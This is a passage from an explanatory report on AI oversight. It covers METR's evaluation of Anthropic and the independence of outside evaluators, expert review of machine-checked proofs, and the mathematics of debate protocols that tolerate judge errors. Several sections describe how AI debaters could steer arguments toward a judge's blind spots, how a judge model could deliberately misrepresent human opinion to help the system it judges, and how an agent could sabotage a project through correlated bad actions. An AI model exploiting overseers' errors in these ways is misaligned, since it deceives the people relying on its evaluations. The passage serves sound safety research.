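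Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An assessor may therefore have a reason to be agreeable even if nobody asks for a favourable verdict, much like securities arbitrators, whom informed firms can strike from the list.

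One member of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably require it to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

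Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss those supervisors, but Anthropic can, as Gyges points out, withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026) but kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's refusal of payment helps with financial independence. Operational independence is harder when the evaluators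 work in the company's offices and need its permission to see anything.

Before that arrangement began, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) set out a stricter standard for outside investigations. Cotra thought it was too early to talk of evaluators "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of those claims were too vague to confirm or disprove. Cotra argued that evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but could form their own views on the difficult scientific questions. Other scientists could also use the published evidence to judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

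METR's November report meets this standard for the index but falls well short for the redacted evidence. Publishing with gaps was better than publishing nothing, because readers learned METR's estimate, its range of uncertainty and what kinds of evidence they were missing. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let elected officials see the evidence without the company's permission.

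### Experts with machine-checked proofs

Two expert panels in November 2026 had a much narrower task because a computer had already checked the mathematics. OpenAI had released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A proof checker confirms that every step follows from the definitions and assumptions it is given, but not that those definitions describe the theory physicists mean or that the theorem answers the question they asked.

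People still have to judge those points, and a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests, a problem that even a correct proof can have.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group assessed machine-checked results that Anthropic had published on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. The main result was a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than expected. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group found that the algorithm does not break the current American standards. It expected the algorithm to improve, but advised organisations to continue moving to those standards.

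No proof checker could determine how far the attack will improve, and the advice was needed before anyone could find out. But Anthropic had published the papers, so other experts could examine the results and disagree. The American standards agency, NIST, made its own assessment within days and said it remained confident in its standards. By contrast, only Anthropic and METR could assess the redacted evidence on research speed.

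### Narrower verdicts and hidden evidence

An AI company can use automated checks to reduce what its reviewers must decide. For the research agent's paper, software could rerun the statistics and confirm that every number matches the logs. The reviewers could then focus on whether the file name revealed the test and whether the result applies to real use. They should state which claims the software checked and which rest on their judgment, because readers may otherwise assume that the whole paper is as certain as its arithmetic.

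If an AI company keeps its logs secret and publishes only an assessor's approval, the public depends on that assessor to notice details, such as a revealing file name, that any reader might have spotted in published logs. When the evidence must stay secret, the company could give it to two assessors who work separately, and let each publish a verdict. The public still couldn't check the evidence, but would learn whether both assessors had reached the same conclusion.

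Nobody with the same access as METR had the job of arguing against its conclusions, as an opponent would in a debate. AI critics might be especially useful for this because a company could let one read all the confidential material and then delete that copy of the critic. A human assessor would remember the material and may later work for a competitor. But if the company also chose and trained the critic, outsiders would have to trust how it did so as well.

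## Debate and recursive protocols that allow for a judge's errors

An AI company that cannot find a perfect judge can still change the rules of a debate so that fewer of the judge's mistakes decide the outcome. Research on such rules is mostly mathematical, so researchers can state exactly which mistakes a protocol tolerates and which assumptions about the judge it depends on.

### The judge as an oracle

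The theory starts with a procedure, which Buhl and colleagues call M, that is so thorough that people would trust its answer but far too long for anyone to carry out. For the research agent's paper, M would list every argument for and against it, every reply to each argument, and so on, and a human judge would answer the question at the end of each branch.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) represents the judge as a function H that takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness because people do not always answer the same way. Theorists call H an oracle because M uses its answers but has no access to how H reaches them. M(H) is the result of running M with that judge.

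A debate follows only one branch of M, and the judge answers only the question at its end. If the debaters play well, the winner should be the side that M(H) supports. Proofs about debate protocols show that the two results match, but not that M(H) is true. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that these proofs define correctness by human judgments. If the judge never thinks that file names matter, the flawed paper may pass under M(H), in which case it will also pass a perfectly played debate.

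M could in principle compensate for the judge's errors by repeating questions to average out random ones, and by approaching the same point through different questions to get around systematic ones. Irving considers this a lot to require of M and looks for a protocol that requires less.

### How little the judge has to check

The number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the work. In one example from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), an AI system drafts a legal contract. The developer could get a verdict on the whole contract by showing a person a small, fixed number of sentences. The debaters rely on their own predictions of what a person would say about the rest.

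*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a debate the judge has to read. It defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict. The main result is that this number grows only logarithmically with the input's length for exactly the problems in the class PSPACE/poly, which are all the problems that efficient debates can decide. For an input of a million bits, they put the number at around 20.

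The method behind this result is cross-examination. One debater writes out the result of every step in a long computation. The other names a single step that does not follow from its inputs. If the computation has m simple steps, the judge reads the location of the disputed step, its result and its two inputs:

bits read = log₂(m) + 3

A computation of a million steps requires about 23 bits, and one of a trillion steps requires about 43. Nearly all of these bits give the address of the disputed step, which is the only thing the judge checks.

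The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and debaters with unlimited computing power. Debate is efficient because the judge checks only one step, but that makes it vulnerable when the judge is fallible. The whole debate depends on that step, which a debater with a stake in the outcome chose, so a single mistake can produce the wrong result. Someone who answered a thousand overlapping questions could get several wrong and still reach the right conclusion.

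### Steering towards a mistake

Suppose a debate about the research paper could end at any of 1,000 questions, and the judge is systematically wrong on ten of them. The judge would be right on 99 percent of questions picked at random, but a debater who can choose the path needs to reach only one of the ten. Even if the debater could reach only 100 questions, chosen at random, there would be a 65 percent chance that the judge was wrong on at least one of them.

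Either debater can exploit the judge's errors. One defending a flawed paper can arrange its argument so that the only false step is one the judge will accept, and one attacking a sound paper can dispute a true step that the judge will reject. Even if an honest opponent notices, the debate still ends on a question that the judge gets wrong.

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, outlines how debaters could steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots in this way. Debaters don't need to know in advance where the blind spots are, because training rewards whatever lines of argument win, as in the judge hacking described earlier. It is uncertain how quickly this would happen with human judges. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so a person judging a far more capable system may fail in different ways.

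Random error gives a debater much less to exploit. If the judge errs at random on 1 percent of occasions, whatever the question, no path is better for a liar than any other. Asking three times and taking the majority reduces the chance of a wrong answer to:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

This is about one in 3,400. But if the debate has reached one of the ten bad questions, the judge will give the same wrong answer all three times.

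### When every sub-answer has to be right

Recursive oversight usually combines many judgments instead of relying on one, which creates a different problem. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 sub-answers to be right, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

Reducing this to 5 percent would require each judgment to be wrong only about once in 2,000 times. Three independent votes on every sub-answer would reduce the 63 percent to about 3 percent, but this again works only for random errors.

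Some evidence suggests that people struggle with this kind of task. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Adding checks can also make a scheme reject good work. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* analyses a person who checks an AI system's claim piece by piece and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Suppose a bad report has errors in a tenth of its many entries. A reviewer checks entries at random and always notices a wrong one, but rejects a correct one 2 percent of the time. The reviewer needs 24 checks to have a 95 percent chance of rejecting the bad report, but would then accept a faultless report only 62 percent of the time.

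The damage from one mistake depends on how the scheme combines the answers. If the conclusion requires all 100 answers, any mistake can overturn it. If it requires only a majority, it survives scattered mistakes but not a large group of related ones. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate and recursive reward modelling may fail because neither has a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, three favourable findings about the next model might all depend on the same compromised evaluation, and a simple count would treat them as three separate reasons for confidence.

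### Letting a debater overwrite some answers

Irving's proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, the prover, argues that a claim is true, and the other, the challenger, argues that it is false. The challenger gets an extra power:

- It chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the total.
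- If the debate uses the judge's answer to a question in that set, the challenger may replace the answer with any other.

The challenger can replace a limited set of the judge's answers without having to show that they were wrong. If the prover's case for a false claim depends on the judge's mistakes, the challenger can correct those mistakes. A dishonest challenger can also replace correct answers, so a prover with a true claim needs an argument that survives this. Irving states that when both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

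With 1,000 equally common questions and ε set at 1 percent, the challenger may overwrite ten answers. Suppose the prover's argument rests on 21 points, all of which the judge accepts. If the conclusion needs every point, the challenger can defeat the argument by overwriting one. If the conclusion needs only a majority, the argument still holds by 11 to 10 after the challenger reverses ten. The drawback of this protection is that a true claim loses if the only argument for it is fragile.

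For the research paper, the prover would need evidence beyond the employee's opinion that the model ignored the file name, such as a repeat of the evaluation with a neutral name or similar results from unrelated tests. That is a sensible standard for approving a release, although some correct papers would not meet it.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use a similar idea without a second debater. They consider computations whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A single AI system reports the result, and the verifier spot-checks the answers the system used. If ε is 1 percent, the system has to falsify more than 1 percent of the answers to change the result. In the simplest case, a random check of 300 answers has about a 95 percent chance of finding a false one.

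Because the verifier picks the questions at random, the AI system cannot control which of its answers are checked. But the check only reveals where the system misreported what the judge would say, not where the judge would be wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with careless slips and confusing wording, but not with a misconception they all share.

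### Which questions the error rate covers

Irving points out a serious gap in the overwriting rule, which is that "1 percent of questions" is undefined until someone specifies how to weight each question. One choice is the natural distribution, the questions that people ordinarily receive. Another is the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters put to the judge.

The judge's error rate on ordinary questions may be very different from its error rate on the questions that decide debates. Suppose people are right on 99 percent of ordinary questions about AI research. Debaters could learn to end every debate on strange questions that almost never come up otherwise, and these could all fall within the remaining 1 percent. The judge might then be wrong in every debate without breaking the assumption about its error rate. If ε, the allowed error rate, is measured on ordinary questions,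 the challenger could also overwrite every answer the judge gave, and no prover could win, whether its argument was true or false.

Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording which questions debates end on. Measuring ε on this distribution makes the limit on overwriting meaningful, but it also makes the assumption that people are rarely wrong much harder to defend, because steering leads debates to the questions that people get wrong. The distribution would also change as the debaters kept training.

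In practice, the challenger cannot list every question it might overwrite. Irving suggests saving a copy of the challenger before the debate begins. For each question, the developer asks a fresh run of this copy whether to overwrite the judge's answer, and tests the copy on a random sample to check that it does not overwrite too often. The challenger then has to work out much of its strategy before it knows where the debate will go. Irving thinks this could be very hard and offers no firm solution.

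### Choosing ε without the right answers

Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that experiments cannot verify ε, because many of the questions that matter have no true answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replied that, in some cases, a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers. Comparing these with the judge's answers gives some idea of the error rate, provided that the developer knows the right distribution. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress on its task, then lower it slightly, though Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

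These options only partly answer the objection. Comparing the judge's decisions with a larger team's reveals mistakes that come from haste or inexperience, but not mistakes the team shares. The second option gives developers as much protection as their resources allow, which may be much less than they need. A company under pressure to release would also have a reason to decide that its resources allowed only a low ε.

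Wei Dai raised a further worry with an analogy in which the judge is an oracle that knows which computer programs eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The challenger can overwrite every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers to all questions about programs. The prover then loses even when it is right, unless it can prove the point without the oracle. A debate about one evaluation of one model could have the same problem if ε is a fraction of all questions about AI research. Counting only questions about that evaluation would prevent this, but the judge might then be wrong on more than a fraction ε of them.

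Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple a model of people. Tired, rushed or stressed judges make more mistakes, many of them close to random, while manipulation pushes mistakes in a predictable direction. An ε measured with rested judges and ordinary arguments could therefore be far below the error rate in a long session with a persuasive AI system.

### Adding jurors

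A jury of several judges can sometimes replace one unreliable judge. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The table gives the results for juries of three and seven.

| Accuracy of each juror (%) | Jury of three (%) | Jury of seven (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 78 | 87 |
| 60 | 65 | 71 |
| 40 | 35 | 29 |
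| 30 | 22 | 13 |

Adding jurors makes a jury's verdict more accurate if each juror is right more than 50 percent of the time, and less accurate if each is right less than 50 percent of the time.

Jurors with an average accuracy of 70 percent may be usually right on some questions and usually wrong on others. Suppose each juror is right 80 percent of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the rest. A jury of seven is then right 80 percent of the time overall, compared with 87 percent if each juror were 70 percent accurate on every question. On the harder fifth, the jury is right just 13 percent of the time, so a debater who is arguing for a wrong answer and can steer towards those questions would rather face the jury than a single juror.

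Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury as a partial remedy for steering, with the same warning that juries help when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated but can amplify a bias the jurors share. The vote counts from human debates described earlier fit this warning, since voting helped much less in groups where most members had started with the same false belief.

AI jurors are cheap, but evidence from 2026 suggests their errors are far from independent. Yang and colleagues measured the correlation between errors when the same model votes repeatedly, where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the votes are always wrong together. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and about 0.7 for those from MiniMax. Predictions that assumed independence were typically 8 or 9 percentage points off the juries' real accuracy. Juries that mixed models from different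 families also did worse than independence would predict.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that even different kinds of AI judge can make the same errors. They compared language models with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On the verdicts where one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. More expensive language models from the same companies also repeated the errors.

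"Wrong" here means different from the human raters' labels, and the raters may have followed conventions that nobody had explained to the AI judges. Some of the shared errors could be differences in how people and models read the grading criteria. Either way, a vote among these models would mostly return the opinion they already share. Jurors are more likely to catch different flaws if they do different work, such as one rerunning the code and another examining how the evaluation was set up.

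### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Even a perfect judge could fail if the debaters cannot find the flaw in an argument. An obfuscated argument contains a false step that neither debater can locate in a reasonable time, though both may know it exists. AISI notes that in OpenAI's earlier experiments with people, dishonest debaters could win with such arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and asserts that none contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one assertion must be false. But to say which one, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no published method can do this quickly for large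 enough numbers on an ordinary computer. Under the original rules, the honest debater loses if it cannot identify the false step.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover still breaks the claim into parts, but its opponent, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each part is true. The prover then chooses one part to debate further and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction, and the reward is larger when the estimate is further off.

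In the prime number example, the estimator could give each of the ten assertions a 90 percent chance of being true and still reject the whole claim, because one false assertion is enough to refute it. The prover does not know where the factor is either, so it will usually pick a true assertion, for which 90 percent is only 10 points too low. If the prover divides that assertion's range into ten again, the estimator's next probabilities are off by only about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw.

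Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this without much more computing power than the prover, but the protocol has several requirements:

- An honest prover must know the answer to every sub-question that the debate might reach.
- The argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have only a small effect on the conclusion.
- Each step must have only a few parts, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number.

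Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false claims, but an honest prover may not be able to win with a true one. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the original definition of stability that affected the main theorem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor protocol that makes stability a rule of the debate. The opponent wins at once by showing that an argument depends too heavily on small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it. If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers do, one mistake could reverse the conclusion, so the opponent would have to check all 50. If the prover says that two-thirds do and the claim is actually false, the opponent can check one of the supposedly supportive papers at random and have about a one-in-four chance of exposing the lie, because about a quarter of those papers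 cannot actually support the claim.

If the debate repeats this at three levels, the chance of reaching a false statement at the end is at least (1/4)³, or one in 64. About 190 runs would catch a false claim with 95 percent probability, while checking every branch would take roughly 970,000 questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments on such problems if it can only use people's answers and has no model of how they reach them.

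All these results treat the human answer as true. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of true statements and wrongly accepts 1 percent of false ones, an honest prover loses 1 percent of runs, while a dishonest one may lose only 2.5 percent. Repeating each question would distinguish the honest prover from the dishonest one if the judge's errors were random. But an estimator trained on human verdicts would also learn to predict people's systematic errors. AISI also says researchers still need to test prover-estimator debate with people and measure how small changes affect such protocols in practice.

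### What the debate safety case asks of its judge

Buhl and colleagues show how these pieces fit into an argument a company could use to justify deploying its research agent. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so the argument has to show first that the trained agent gives the same answers as a slightly altered version of M, and second that every slightly altered version of M is right on most questions. Avoiding obfuscated arguments supports the first step, while the second depends on stability and on the judge.

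In practice, a model that imitates human judges would decide most debates, so the case needs separate limits on how far people's verdicts systematically differ from the truth and how far the model's systematically differ from people's. Trial debates could provide evidence about people's errors, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how low the error rate has to be, and that trials might miss biases no one has thought to look for.

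The judge model could also misrepresent human opinion deliberately, perhaps to help the system it is judging. Buhl and colleagues suggest using tests to argue that the model is incapable of such deception, but they are unsure that this argument would hold for a model capable enough to be a good judge. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people are likely to get wrong. Irving's overwriting rule would allow this for up to a fraction ε of questions.

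If each judge sees only the end of one branch, the combined argument may be invalid even when every judge answers correctly. In one branch, the prover could use "the model noticed the test" to mean that the model mentioned the test, and in another to mean that the model changed its behaviour. Cross-examination can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate cannot.

As a final check, the company would hold several debates about each finished paper and use it only if it passed them all. If a flawed paper had an independent 10 percent chance of passing each debate, only one in 1,000 flawed papers would pass three. But a paper with a kind of flaw that the judge consistently missed could pass three debates as easily as one.

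The judge's error rate also determines how much harm the agent could do before the company retrained it. Suppose sabotaging a project takes five bad actions, the agent takes 200 actions in a run, and the safety case limits bad actions to 1 percent of the total. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of five or more in a run is about 5 percent. If they all depend on one thing the judge overlooks, such as file names, they are likely to occur together, and the chance could be much higher. Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques can support a strong safety case of this kind.
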